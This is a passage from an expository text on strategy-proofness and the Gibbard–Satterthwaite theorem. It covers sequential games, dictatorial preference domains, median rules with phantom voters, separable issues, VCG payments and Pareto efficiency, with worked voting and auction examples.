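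However, if voter 2 voted for b instead of copying, a voter 3 who also preferred b would want to do the same. Some theorists therefore use *perfect* ex post equilibrium, which requires the plans to remain mutual best replies after any earlier moves. *Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (2020) applies this requirement to games in which people repeatedly choose an object from a menu. For a rule that never leaves anyone worse off than if she had stayed out, honest choice can be such an equilibrium in one of these games only if the rule is strategy-proof and satisfies a condition called monotonic discoverability, which some strategy-proof rules fail.

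In an ex post equilibrium, a player's plan may respond to anything she hears during the game, but may not depend on what she knows about the others' preferences from outside it. So a staged game can avoid the impossibility result only if its players use knowledge of one another's preferences, or at least beliefs about them.

In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, players start with probabilities for each other's preferences, update them as they watch the moves, and choose what is best for them on average. This is a weaker requirement than strategy-proofness, so some rules that are not strategy-proof satisfy it. Staging the game does not add to these rules, because Xiong (2024) proves in *Mechanism Design with Sequential-Move Games* that any social choice function a staged game can produce in such an equilibrium can also be produced by a game with simultaneous moves. The same equivalence holds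 for dominant plans, but not for obvious strategy-proofness, which depends on the order of moves. Stages can also matter when players know each other's preferences exactly, because they can then work out what later movers will do.

The revelation principle also does not guarantee that the sealed report works as well in practice as the game it replaces. The principle reproduces one equilibrium of the original game, but the new game may have others. In an example from Whitmeyer's *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026), two people each hold one of two types of private information, and each wants above all to be honest if the other is honest and to lie if the other lies. If the designer asks them for direct reports, they may both lie. She can prevent this by adding a third message whose payoffs make it better than any lie but worse than the truth, which leaves honesty as the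 only equilibrium. Whitmeyer proves that a designer can always replace a game with direct reports at no loss only if she assumes the players will choose the equilibrium she likes best.

### How a public move can destroy dominance

By the revelation argument, a staged game with dominant plans yields a strategy-proof rule. But a rule that is strategy-proof when people submit their preferences in sealed reports may not give them dominant plans when they report in turn.

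The median rule for outcomes on a line is strategy-proof under the limits on preferences described earlier. Suppose three voters each choose 1, 2 or 3. Voter 1 names her number first, in public, and then voters 2 and 3 write theirs down at the same time. Suppose also that voters 2 and 3 both plan to write 3 if she names 1, and 2 otherwise.

| Voter 1 says | Voters 2 and 3 say | Median |
|---|---|---|
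| 1 | 3 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 and 2 | 2 |

If voter 1's favourite is 1, honesty gives her 3, the outcome she likes least, while saying 2 gives her 2, so honesty is no longer dominant. Saying 2 isn't dominant either, because if the other two were going to say 1 and 3 regardless, she could get 1 by saying 1. Voter 1 now has no dominant plan. Honesty by all three voters is still an ex post equilibrium, because voters 2 and 3 would then report their true favourites whatever she said, and she cannot gain by lying against fixed reports.

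The plans of voters 2 and 3 can be reasonable. Suppose both like 3 best. If voter 1 says 1, they honestly say 3, and 3 wins. If she says 2, and each expects the other to say 2, neither can change the median, so neither loses anything by saying 2 as well. Voter 1 then gains by misreporting, and 2 wins although two of the three voters want 3. This can happen because voters 2 and 3 write at the same time. If voter 3 could hear voter 2 first, voter 2 would say 3, expecting voter 3 to do the same, and 3 would win.

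Schummer and Velez (2019), in *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings*, examine public reports made one after another. One of their examples is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. When bids are sealed, bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. When bids are public and sequential, a last bidder who sees that she has lost may as well bid zero, and earlier bidders may then want to bid dishonestly to make her give up. Economists call this auction rule *bossy* because her bid can change what the winner pays without changing her own outcome. Under a non-bossy rule, a false report that doesn't change the reporter's own outcome doesn't change anyone else's. Median voting and many other strategy-proof rules are non-bossy.

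Non-bossiness solves much of the problem. Schummer and Velez show that when players report publicly, in a fixed order, to a strategy-proof and non-bossy rule, every equilibrium leaves them exactly as well off as honesty would, provided that no group's private information ever rules out a preference that someone outside the group might have. This condition holds if players know each other's preferences, or if their preferences are independent draws from the same distribution.

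When preferences are strongly correlated, people may misreport them in a game played in stages, even under a strategy-proof rule. In one example, four people divide four units of a good by uniform rationing, and each wants a particular amount and dislikes getting more or less. Suppose persons 1 to 4 want 3, 1, 0 and 0 units. Honest reports would give everyone exactly that, but in the equilibrium, person 1 always reports 2.5 when she wants 3. If she reported 3, person 2 would be surprised and would conclude that persons 3 and 4 want two units each. Person 2 would then expect a single unit from any report of 1 or more, so she would feel free to report 2. Once persons 3 and 4 reported 0, the first two would get two units each. Person 1 avoids this by reporting 2.5, and the rule hands out 2.5, 1, 0.25 and 0.25 units. Person 2 is as well off as under honest reporting and the other three are worse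 off, so the outcome violates the Pareto condition.

### What hiding a move restores

In the median game, suppose that voter 1 still goes first but voters 2 and 3 cannot hear her. Their numbers can no longer depend on hers, so she faces two fixed reports and honesty is dominant again. Honesty stopped being dominant in the original game because the later voters heard her number, not because she moved first.

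Wang and Zheng (2025), in *On the Dominance of Truth-telling in Gradual Mechanisms*, prove this in general for games in which people reveal their preferences step by step, narrowing down their earlier reports. They show that three kinds of change are enough to convert any such game into the direct mechanism for the same rule: asking a player for more detail at the end of the game, merging two successive moves between which she learns nothing, and withholding information she would otherwise have received. The first two don't affect whether honesty is dominant. Withholding information never stops honesty from being dominant, but the reverse change, giving a player more information, can. Withholding all this information therefore makes honesty dominant whenever the rule is strategy-proof, which is a necessary condition for honesty to be dominant in any of these games.

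A designer can sometimes let players see some of the earlier reports. Wang and Zheng's condition applies wherever player i can reply differently depending on what player j has reported. Honesty must then leave j at least as well off as a lie, however i replies to each report and whatever fixed plans the other players follow. The three-voter median fails this test because a single hostile voter can move the result from 1 to 3. A two-voter version, with a fixed ballot for 2 in place of the third voter, passes. If voter 1's favourite is 1 and she reports it publicly, the median of her report, the reply and the fixed 2 is either 1 or 2. If she reports anything else, the median is 2 or 3, so no reply can make her regret honesty.

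Whether honest bidding is safe in an auction can depend on exactly what the auctioneer reveals, and when. Suppose bidder 2 hears bidder 1's bid in a second-price auction. She might plan to outbid one particular amount and bid zero against any other. If bidder 1's true value is that amount, bidding honestly loses her the item, while nearly any other bid wins it for nothing. A rising-price auction avoids this by revealing bids gradually, and the auctioneer can safely publish everything that happened at earlier prices. Wang and Zheng find that the auctioneer may also publish all the bidders' decisions at the current price once two of them have chosen to stay in. A bidder who drops out at that point has lost whatever anyone does next, so the others can't punish or reward her. Any further disclosure would give some bidder a reason to misstate her value.

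## Which sets of preferences force dictatorship

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns the universal domain, which contains 3,628,800 rankings when there are ten outcomes. A designer may know that most of these rankings never occur, and the median rule shows that such knowledge can make a strategy-proof rule without a dictator possible. Since the late 1970s, economists have tried to work out how many rankings must remain possible before strategy-proofness again implies a dictator.

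In this section, all voters draw their rankings from the same set, called a domain. A domain is *dictatorial* if every strategy-proof rule on it that satisfies unanimity has a dictator. The number of rankings in a domain is a poor guide to whether it is dictatorial. With ten outcomes, some domains of 34 rankings are dictatorial, while the domain of all 512 rankings that are single-peaked along a given line allows many strategy-proof, unanimous rules without a dictator.

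### Monotonic rules

In 1977 Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite proved a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem that replaces strategy-proofness with monotonicity. On the universal domain, every monotonic social choice function with at least three possible outcomes always selects the same person's favourite among them. This follows directly from the original theorem, because monotonicity and strategy-proofness are equivalent on that domain.

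The theorem matters because monotonicity also arises when players know each other's preferences. Suppose they play a game and reach a Nash equilibrium with outcome x, meaning that no player can do better by changing her own plan alone. Now change the players' rankings so that no outcome moves above x in any of them. Any outcome a player could reach by switching plans was no better for her than x, and still is not, so the same plans remain an equilibrium. A social choice function that gives the game's only equilibrium outcome at every profile must therefore be monotonic.

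Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, combine this argument with the 1977 theorem. On the universal domain, no game can fully implement a non-dictatorial social choice function with three or more possible outcomes in Nash equilibrium, even if the players know one another's preferences. This result depends on the rule choosing a single winner. The rule that returns every outcome satisfying the weak Pareto condition is monotonic, and with three or more players a game can fully implement it.

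### Rich domains

On a smaller domain, every strategy-proof rule is still monotonic if rankings are strict, since the earlier proof changes one person's report at a time and uses only the rankings in the two profiles. A monotonic rule, however, may not be strategy-proof. Suppose the only allowed rankings are a b c d and b a d c, and the rule depends only on voter 1's report, electing c if she reports a b c d and b if she reports b a d c. The rule is monotonic, because c falls below d when she switches from the first ranking to the second, and b falls below a when she switches back. But if her true ranking is a b c d, she gets c by reporting it and could get b, which she prefers, by lying.

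The earlier proof that monotonicity implies strategy-proofness would require moving b to the top of voter 1's true ranking, giving b a c d, which this domain does not contain. Dasgupta and colleagues worked out which rankings have to be available. For strict rankings, their condition covers any two allowed rankings R and R′ and any two outcomes x and y. There must be an allowed ranking R″ in which x is still above everything that was below it in R, and y is still above everything that was below it in R′, unless x is above y in R and below y in R′. In that case, R″ would have to place x above y and y above x. They call a domain that meets this condition *rich*.

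In the example, let R be the ranking a b c d with x = c, and let R′ be b a d c with y = b. Richness then requires the domain to contain a ranking R″ that puts b first and c above d. The domain has no such ranking, so it is not rich.

On a rich domain, every monotonic social choice function is strategy-proof, for groups as well as individuals. Suppose x wins when everyone reports honestly, but some group can get y, which all its members prefer, if each member i reports R′ᵢ instead of the true ranking Rᵢ.

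1. No member ranks x above y in her true ranking, so the exception does not apply, and each member has an allowed ranking R″ᵢ of the kind described.
2. Let the whole group report these rankings while everyone else reports as before. Compared with the honest reports, x has fallen below nothing new, so by monotonicity x wins.
3. Compared with the false reports, y has fallen below nothing new, so y wins.

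Since x and y cannot both win, no group can gain by lying together. For strict rankings on a rich domain, a rule that is safe against individual lies is therefore also safe against coordinated ones.

Richness does not imply dictatorship. Dasgupta and colleagues show that the single-peaked rankings form a rich domain, and the median rule is strategy-proof and non-dictatorial there. Later writers use a different condition, calling a domain *minimally rich* if every outcome comes first in some allowed ranking. A domain containing a single ranking is rich in the 1979 sense but not minimally rich. The domain a b c d, b a d c, c a b d, d a b c is minimally rich but not rich in the 1979 sense, for the same reason as before.

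### How few rankings are enough

The direct proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem needs only that voters can rank any two outcomes first and second. Aswal, Chatterji and Sen showed in *Dictatorial Domains* (1999, published in a journal in 2003) that a weaker condition is enough. Two outcomes are *connected* if one allowed ranking has them first and second and another has them second and first. A domain, or set of allowed rankings, is *linked* if the outcomes can be put in a sequence where the second is connected to the first and each later one is connected to at least two before it. The paper proves that with three or more outcomes, every linked domain is dictatorial for any number of voters.

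With four outcomes, these ten of the 24 rankings form a linked domain:

- a b c d, b a c d, a c b d, c a b d, b c a d, c b a d
- a d b c, d a b c, b d a c, d b a c

The sequence is a, b, c, d. Outcomes a and b are connected, and c and d are each connected to both a and b but not to each other. The order of c and d doesn't matter.

The same construction works for any number M of outcomes. Connecting a to b and every other outcome to both requires 2M − 3 connections, and each connection requires two rankings, for a total of 4M − 6 rankings. No linked domain is smaller. The last column of the table counts the single-peaked rankings, which do not form a dictatorial domain.

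| Outcomes | All rankings | One ranking for each choice of first and second | Smallest linked domain | Single-peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 90 | 34 | 512 |

The proof uses menus, as in the two-voter proof given earlier, and adds the outcomes one at a time. It starts with a, b and c, which are all connected to one another. For these three, the familiar argument shows that one voter, say voter 1, can get whichever she likes as long as voter 2's favourite is also one of them. To add d, suppose voter 2 ranks a first and d second, and voter 1 ranks d first and b second. If d were not on voter 1's menu, she would get b. But then voter 2 could report d as his favourite, and d, which he prefers to b, would win by unanimity. So d must be on the menu. More steps of this kind show that the menu always contains every outcome, which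 makes voter 1 a dictator.

The theorem also applies outside elections. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) uses it to study votes on how to divide a budget, and needs a stronger version that allows ties below second place in voters' rankings.

Aswal and colleagues also showed that a domain is not dictatorial if, for some alternatives a and b, everyone who ranks a first ranks b second. Suppose voter 1's favourite wins unless it is a, in which case voter 2 chooses between a and b. This rule has no dictator, and voter 2 never has a reason to lie. Voter 1 gets her favourite unless it is a and voter 2 prefers b. She then gets her second choice, and no other report would get her a.

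With three outcomes, removing any one of the six rankings creates this situation. For example, if nobody can rank a first, c second and b third, then everyone who ranks a first ranks b second. The impossibility therefore needs all six rankings, whereas with ten outcomes it can hold with fewer than one in 100,000 of the possible rankings.

### Ruling out only small lies

We can also weaken the hypotheses by considering fewer lies. A rule is *locally strategy-proof* if nobody can gain by a report that swaps two neighbouring outcomes in her true ranking. For someone who ranks a b c, the condition covers the reports b a c and a c b, but not c b a. Panda, Pramanik and Saxena (2026), in *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship*, argue that this requirement can be appropriate in its own right, because people may lack the ability or the information to report anything far from the truth.

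Preventing only these small lies is enough to force dictatorship on the universal domain, because earlier work had shown that every locally strategy-proof rule there is fully strategy-proof.

For other domains, Panda and colleagues give a condition with two parts. First, it must be possible to get from any allowed ranking to any other by repeatedly swapping adjacent outcomes without leaving the domain. Second, from any allowed ranking, it must be possible to bring each of at least two other outcomes to the top by making swaps that leave first place unchanged, followed by one more swap. They prove that every domain on which local strategy-proofness and unanimity imply dictatorship meets this condition. They also prove the converse, assuming that every locally strategy-proof and unanimous rule on the domain depends only on voters' favourites, and they conjecture that this assumption is unnecessary.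 For fully strategy-proof rules, they prove without this assumption that every minimally rich domain meeting the condition is dictatorial.

Single-peaked rankings fail the test. If the outcomes a, b, c, d lie on a line in that order, the only single-peaked ranking with a first is a b c d, and the only swap of two consecutively ranked outcomes that changes its first place puts b first.

The universal domain passes this test, and so does a domain of 12 rankings of four outcomes that mixes two kinds of voter. Suppose a village is choosing where on its main street to allow a pub. Some residents each have a favourite spot and want the pub as close to it as possible. Others each have a spot they want the pub as far from as possible, and their preferences are called *single-dipped*. If all residents are of the first kind, the median rule works. If all are of the second kind, everyone's favourite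 site is one end of the street, and a majority vote between the two ends is strategy-proof. When any resident might be of either kind, neither rule works. Achuthankutty and Roy (2018) show in *Dictatorship on top-circular domains* that the combined domain is dictatorial, and the 12-ranking example is dictatorial even when the rule only has to prevent small lies.

Preventing small lies can be a much weaker requirement than preventing all lies. Panda and colleagues point to a set of eight rankings of four outcomes, known as a circular domain, on which every strategy-proof rule satisfying unanimity is dictatorial. No two of the eight rankings differ by a single swap, so nobody can tell a small lie, and every rule, including plurality, is locally strategy-proof.

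### Outcomes on a line

A ranking is *single-peaked* if it meets the condition given earlier for the median rule, that the voter prefers the closer of any two outcomes on the same side of her favourite. The condition does not restrict how she compares an outcome on the left with one on the right. The last place in such a ranking always goes to one end of the line, the next-to-last place goes to one end of what remains, and so on. There are two choices at each of the M − 1 steps before a single outcome is left, so M outcomes allow 2ᴹ⁻¹ single-peaked rankings.

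Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, traces the median rule to the economist Duncan Black in 1948. In 1980 Hervé Moulin showed that a rule that treats n voters alike and depends only on their favourites is strategy-proof exactly when it selects the median of the n favourites and n + 1 fixed votes, which the designer places on the line in advance. These fixed votes, also called phantom voters, may sit at the ends of the line. If the rule must also satisfy the Pareto condition, n − 1 fixed votes are enough.

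Weymark shows that a strategy-proof rule on this domain depends only on favourites exactly when its possible outcomes form an unbroken stretch of the line. Every onto rule meets this condition, so little generality is lost by considering only rules that depend only on favourites.

Suppose three housemates must agree on a temperature between 15 and 25 degrees. Their favourites are 17, 20 and 24, and the two fixed votes are 18 and 19. The result is the median of these five numbers, 19. The housemate who wants 20 might try to raise the result.

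| She reports | All five votes in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the truth) | 17, 18, 19, 20, 24 | 19 |
| 25 | 17, 18, 19, 24, 25 | 19 |
| 15 | 15, 17, 18, 19, 24 | 18 |

Exaggerating doesn't change the result, because her vote is already above the median. She can change it only by voting below 19, which lowers it. In general, the other four votes determine her menu. Here they are 17, 18, 19 and 24, so the median of all five must lie between the middle two, 18 and 19. The rule picks the point in that interval closest to her report, so an honest report gives her the point closest to her favourite, which is the one she likes best.

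The argument fails for a voter whose preferences aren't single-peaked. Spending on a bridge can be placed on a line, but a voter might want an expensive bridge most and prefer no bridge to a cheap one. If voting honestly would lead to a cheap bridge, she may do better by asking for none.

The designer can use fixed votes to influence the result. If there are two, one at 15 and one at 25, they cancel out and the median favourite, 20, wins. If both are at 15, the lowest favourite, 17, wins. With four fixed votes all at 18, the result is always 18, even if all three housemates want 24. With only two fixed votes, a favourite shared by all three housemates always wins.

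Rules that treat voters differently have more parameters, one for each group of voters, including the empty group. In one such rule for two housemates, housemate 1 gets his favourite temperature if it is at least 18. If it is lower, housemate 2 can raise the temperature, but only up to 18. Dictatorship is an extreme case of these rules.

All the rules in Moulin's characterisation also resist lies by groups, as one would expect from the richness of the domain. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, a 2022 survey, notes that the characterisation still holds under this stronger requirement.

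The same rules can be described as a series of yes-or-no questions. For the housemates, the result is at most 17 if all three favourites are at most 17, at most 18 if two favourites are at most 18, and at most 19 if one favourite is at most 19. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) relates the two descriptions in general, so a designer can specify a rule either by its fixed votes or by which groups can hold the result at or below each point.

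### Separate yes-or-no issues

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to build a library and whether to build a swimming pool. The four possible outcomes are both, the library only, the pool only, and neither. A councillor's preferences are *separable* if her view on each project doesn't depend on what happens to the other. For example, if she wants the library when there is a pool, she also wants it when there isn't one.

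With separable preferences, the council can vote on each project separately and build whatever gets a majority. If a member wants the library, voting against it can only cause it to fail, which is worse for her whatever happens to the pool. Lying on both issues doesn't help either, since each lie can only move its own issue the wrong way. A designer may also set a different threshold for each issue, or list the groups whose support is enough to pass it. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (2022) notes that such rules, called voting by committees, are the only onto and strategy-proof rules on this domain. These rules can violate the Pareto condition even though they are onto.

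Aswal and colleagues show how fragile this solution is. Suppose the council has promised to build something, so that "neither" is no longer possible. Separate majority votes no longer work, because if one councillor of three wants only the library, another only the pool, and the third neither, both projects fail. No other rule can replace them without a dictator. Consider how councillors can rank the three outcomes that remain:

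- One who would like neither may rank them library, pool, both or pool, library, both.
- One who wants both may rank them both, library, pool or both, pool, library.
- One who wants only the library must rank them library, both, pool.
- One who wants only the pool must rank them pool, both, library.

These are all six possible rankings of three outcomes, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies, and any onto, strategy-proof rule is dictatorial. Aswal and colleagues prove that excluding one combination also forces dictatorship for any larger number of issues. Limiting how many candidates a club may elect, such as to at most three out of ten, has the same effect.

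The result depends on some councillors preferring the excluded outcome. If nobody wants "neither", only the last four rankings in the list remain. They are single-peaked on a line with the library at one end, the pool at the other and "both" in the middle, so the median rule is available again.

### Preferences with money

If people can make payments, a designer can often assume that each person cares only about the decision and her own payment, and that each additional dollar is worth the same to her. In a sealed second-price auction, a bidder's menu has two options: getting the item at the highest rival bid, or getting nothing. Her bid doesn't affect the price. If the item is worth 50 to her and the highest rival bid is 40, an honest bid wins it for 40. If the highest rival bid is 60, she loses, which she prefers to paying 60. The rule is onto in the sense that any bidder can win, and nobody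 is a dictator.

As with the council, strategy-proofness here depends on the restriction on preferences. Suppose the bidder also loses 30 if one particular rival gets the item. If that rival bids 70, she would rather win at 70, for a net loss of 20, than lose 30 by letting him have it. If someone else bids 70, she would rather lose the auction. With sealed bids, she can't tell which case she is in, so she has no dominant bid.

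The second-price auction belongs to a family of rules developed by William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Dasgupta and colleagues consider a public project that goes ahead if people's reported net values add up to at least zero. Reporting truthfully is a dominant plan only if each person receives a payment equal to the sum of the others' reported values when the project goes ahead, plus an amount that her own report cannot affect. Suppose that amount is chosen so that nobody pays unless her report changes the decision, and three people value a project at 1, 1 and −5. The total is −3, so the project does not go ahead if everyone is truthful. If person 1 alone reports 10, it goes ahead, and she pays 4, the loss her report causes the other two. The project is worth only 1 to her, so she ends up 3 worse off than if she had told the truth.

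But if persons 1 and 2 both report 10, the project goes ahead and neither pays anything, because neither report changes the decision given the other. Both gain 1, and person 3 loses 5. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that no rule of this type is safe against manipulation by groups, a result they credit to Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont.

The rules can fail in this way because preferences with money do not form a rich domain. A person who values the project at 1 would rather have no project than have it and pay 2. A person who values it at 10 would rather have it than go without it and receive 9. A rich domain would have to include someone with both preferences, which is impossible because she would have to value the project at less than 2 and more than 9. These payment rules also usually do not balance the budget, so they can waste money.

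### What separates the two kinds of domain

In the council's original decision, with all four outcomes possible, there are eight separable rankings. The circular domain mentioned earlier also has eight rankings, and with suitable labels the two sets differ only in the order of the last two outcomes in each ranking. In the table, B stands for both projects, L for the library only, P for the pool only and N for neither.

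| Favourite | Separable rankings | Circular domain |
|---|---|---|
| B | B L P N, B P L N | B L N P, B P N L |
| L | L B N P, L N B P | L B P N, L N P B |
| P | P B N L, P N B L | P B L N, P N L B |
| N | N L P B, N P L B | N L B P, N P B L |

The separable domain allows voting by committees. The circular domain is dictatorial, although it allows each voter the same first and second choices as the separable domain. Neither domain is linked, because neither has three outcomes that are all connected to one another.

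Suppose there are two councillors, and a project is built only if both vote for it. Councillor 1 ranks the outcomes B P N L, which is possible only in the circular domain, and councillor 2's favourite is L. If both vote honestly, only the library is built, which is councillor 1's last choice. If she votes against the library, nothing is built, which she prefers. She wants a library only if there is also a pool, so voting against the library is no longer certain to hurt her.

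In each domain that escapes the impossibility, the designer knows in advance how a voter would feel about any change her lies could cause. If she misreports her favourite temperature, she can only move the result farther away on the same side, or past her favourite to a worse point on the menu. A false vote on a separable issue can only produce the answer she likes less on that issue, and a false bid can only win her an item at too high a price or lose it at a price she would have been glad to pay. If the domain also includes voters who might welcome such a change, the rule is no longer strategy-proof, and in a dictatorial domain no other rule without a dictator can replace it.

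Finding the exact boundary is harder. Aswal and colleagues settle the case of four outcomes. A domain is dictatorial if every outcome is connected to at least two others and one is connected to all three. If every outcome is connected to exactly two others, the domain is dictatorial if and only if, for each pair that is not connected, some ranking has one of them first and the other not last, or one of them second and the other not third. In the table, B and N are not connected. In the separable rankings, N is always last when B is first and third when B is second. In the circular domain, N is third when B is first, which meets the condition for this pair. If some outcome is connected to fewer than two others, the domain is not dictatorial. For five or more outcomes, Panda and colleagues report that a complete characterisation is still an open problem.

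## What the Pareto condition adds

The results on dictatorial domains assume only unanimity, which restricts a rule only when everyone has the same favourite. The Pareto condition forbids choosing an outcome whenever everyone prefers another, even if their favourites differ. For strategy-proof rules on the universal domain of strict rankings, the two conditions are equivalent. On smaller domains, or when people can be indifferent, a strategy-proof rule can satisfy unanimity but not the Pareto condition.

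### When unanimity is enough

The earlier proof that a strategy-proof, onto rule satisfies unanimity works on every domain of strict rankings. Proving the Pareto condition from unanimity is harder, because the proof moves an outcome to the top of every ranking, and a restricted domain may not contain the resulting rankings.

The assumption that no group of voters can manipulate the rule can replace this step. Suppose an onto rule chooses x although everyone prefers y. Since y wins at some other profile, the voters could all report that profile and get y. Under strict rankings, an onto rule that no group can manipulate must therefore satisfy the Pareto condition. No group can manipulate a strategy-proof rule on a rich domain, such as the single-peaked rankings, so a strategy-proof rule on such a domain satisfies the Pareto condition if it is unanimous.

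When the three housemates choose a temperature by taking the median of their favourites and two fixed votes, the result always lies within the range of their favourites. Raising the temperature from there would hurt the housemate with the lowest favourite, and lowering it would hurt the one with the highest.

### Three councillors and three projects

Separable preferences do not form a rich domain. Suppose three councillors vote separately on a library, a pool and a theatre. Councillor 1 wants only the library, councillor 2 only the pool and councillor 3 only the theatre. Each councillor gets 3 points if she gets her way on her own project, and 1 point for each of the other two on which she gets her way.

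| What the council builds | Councillor 1 | Councillor 2 | Councillor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Library only | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Library and pool | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each project loses by two votes to one, so the council builds nothing, although all three councillors would rather build everything. The rule is strategy-proof and satisfies unanimity. Councillor 1 can't get the library built by herself, and a false vote for the pool would only lose her a point. But if councillors 1 and 2 both vote for the library and the pool, each gets 4 points instead of 2.

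The proof for the universal domain would move "all three" to the top of councillor 1's ranking and leave the rest in order. She would then want a pool if the council also built a theatre, but not if it built only the library. Such preferences are not separable, so the restricted domain does not contain them.

Majority voting with an odd number of voters can't fail in this way when there are only two projects. Everyone would prefer to reverse both decisions only if everyone had been outvoted on at least one. Fewer than half of the voters are outvoted on each project, so the two groups together can't include everybody.

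With three or more projects, any strategy-proof rule that satisfies the Pareto condition must be dictatorial. Every onto and strategy-proof rule on this domain decides each project separately, based on who votes for it. A group *can lose* on a project if, in some vote on that project, the losing side is exactly that group.

1. Suppose three groups can lose on three different projects, and every councillor belongs to at least one of the groups. Then there is a profile at which every councillor loses a vote on some project. If she cares more about that project than about the other two together, she would like to reverse all three decisions. So the Pareto condition rules out three such groups. One of them may be empty, since nobody loses a unanimous vote.
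2. When the councillors split into two sides, one side loses. If group S can lose on the library, then by step 1 the people outside S can't lose on the pool, so S can. The same groups can therefore lose on every project.
3. If S and T can both lose, then by step 1 the people outside both groups can't. So S and T combined can lose.
4. By unanimity, all the councillors together can't lose. If each could lose alone, step 3 would let them all lose together, so some councillor d can't lose alone. Everyone except d can then lose as a group. If a group containing d could lose as well, step 3 would again let all the councillors lose together. So d never loses.

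Majority rule is therefore inefficient because it has neither a dictator nor an incentive to lie. *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, by Basteck and Lojkine (2026), gives a test for whether another strategy-proof rule could at least reduce this inefficiency. If every outcome is a possible favourite, one strategy-proof rule is at least as good as another for everyone at every profile, and sometimes better, exactly when everyone's menus under the first rule always contain their menus under the second and are sometimes larger. Under majority voting by three councillors, each councillor decides every project on which the other two disagree. Any rule whose menus contain these must also let each councillor do so, which means that any two councillors who agree must win. Only majority voting has this property, so no strategy-proof rule improves on it in this way.

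### Locations on a curved boundary

On some domains, all the efficiency conditions are equivalent for strategy-proof rules because each of them already forces dictatorship. Suppose a group must choose a point on a sphere, and everyone wants it as close as possible to her own ideal point. A sphere has no left-to-right ordering, so there is no median, and the average of several points lies below the surface. In *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers*, Chen and Wang (2026) prove that every strategy-proof rule satisfying unanimity always selects the same person's ideal point. Earlier work had left open whether even the stronger Pareto condition implied this. They also show that for strategy-proof rules in this setting, being onto, unanimity, weak Pareto and Pareto are all equivalent to dictatorship.

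The result holds for the boundary of any strictly convex body in two or more dimensions, one whose boundary contains no straight segments. Each person reports a direction and wants the outcome to be as far in that direction as possible. If the group may also choose points inside the body, it can choose the average of everyone's favourite points. This rule is strategy-proof because a person's report affects only her own part of the average, and reporting truthfully makes that part as good as possible for her.

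But averaging violates the Pareto condition. Suppose the body is a disc of radius 1, and one person wants to go as far east as possible and the other as far north as possible. The average of their favourite points is 0.5 east and 0.5 north. The point 0.7 east and 0.7 north is inside the disc, and both people prefer it. The boundary requirement therefore excludes a compromise that was already inefficient, unless the two people want to go in opposite directions.

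### Indifference

When voters can be indifferent between outcomes, the weak and full Pareto conditions can differ even on the largest domain. Suppose there are two voters, voter 1 always gets her favourite, and the rule breaks ties alphabetically. If a and b are her joint favourites and voter 2 prefers b, the rule chooses a. This rule is onto and strategy-proof, and it satisfies the weak Pareto condition but not the full one.

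The natural repair is to let voter 2 choose among voter 1's favourites, then voter 3 among whatever remains tied, and so on. Gibbard discusses this rule, called a *serial dictatorship*, and notes that nobody can gain by lying under it. If all the voters get a turn, it also satisfies the Pareto condition. But it isn't monotonic. Suppose a wins because voter 1 prefers it to everything else. If b then rises to tie with a in her ranking, voter 2 can choose b, even though a has not fallen below any alternative.

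This conflict affects every rule that satisfies the Pareto condition, even one that can select several outcomes at once. Maskin and Sjostrom give a short argument that goes back to Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler. Suppose that at some profile people disagree about the best outcome and the rule selects a. Then some person j prefers another outcome b to a. Now let everyone else become indifferent between a and b, with nothing else changed. Monotonicity requires the rule to keep selecting a. But b is now better for j and equally good for everyone else, so the Pareto condition excludes a.

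When players know each other's preferences, the equilibrium outcomes of any game are monotonic. No game can therefore fully implement a Pareto rule in Nash equilibrium if people's preferences may include any ties. This argument does not apply to the weak Pareto condition, because the people who have become indifferent do not strictly prefer b.

### Lotteries

The Pareto condition also determines how much randomization can help. Gibbard's 1977 theorem covers schemes that assign each alternative a probability based on the voters' strict rankings. Such a scheme is strategy-proof if honesty maximizes a voter's expected utility for every utility scale that fits her ranking. This holds exactly when swapping two neighbouring alternatives on a voter's ballot never changes the probability of any other alternative and never lowers the probability of the one she moves up.

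Plurality with random tie-breaking fails this test. Suppose one voter votes for b, another votes for c, and a third ranks a first, b second and c third. If the third votes for a, each candidate wins with probability 1/3. If she swaps a and b, b wins for certain, so the probability of c falls from 1/3 to 0. If a is worth 1 to her, b is worth 0.9 and c is worth 0, the swap raises her expected utility from about 0.63 to 0.9.

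For three or more alternatives, the options narrow as the efficiency requirement becomes stricter.

| Requirement besides strategy-proofness | Schemes that remain |
|---|---|
| None | Lotteries over schemes that each respond to one voter or choose from a fixed pair |
| An alternative never wins if everyone prefers another | Lotteries over dictatorships |
| No other lottery is better for everyone | A single dictatorship |

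One scheme that meets only the basic requirement draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them. It can draw x and y when everyone prefers z. Any scheme restricted to a fixed pair has this problem, so the Pareto requirement in the second row excludes it. Each remaining scheme responds to only one voter, k. Suppose such a scheme can choose y when k prefers x. It ignores the other ballots, so it can still choose y when everyone prefers x. Each of these schemes must therefore always choose its voter's favourite. Gibbard credits this result to Hugo Sonnenschein.

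The third requirement concerns the lottery before the draw. Suppose the rule draws one of two ballots with equal probability:

| Alternative | Worth to voter 1 | Worth to voter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| z | 0 | 1 |

Honest ballots give each voter an expected utility of 0.5, but choosing y for certain would give both 0.6. Changing the odds doesn't help. If the rule draws voter 1's ballot with probability p, both voters prefer y to the lottery whenever y is worth more than p to voter 1 and more than 1 − p to voter 2. Such utilities exist unless p is 0 or 1, in which case one voter is the dictator. Gibbard shows that the same conclusion holds when ballots may express indifference.

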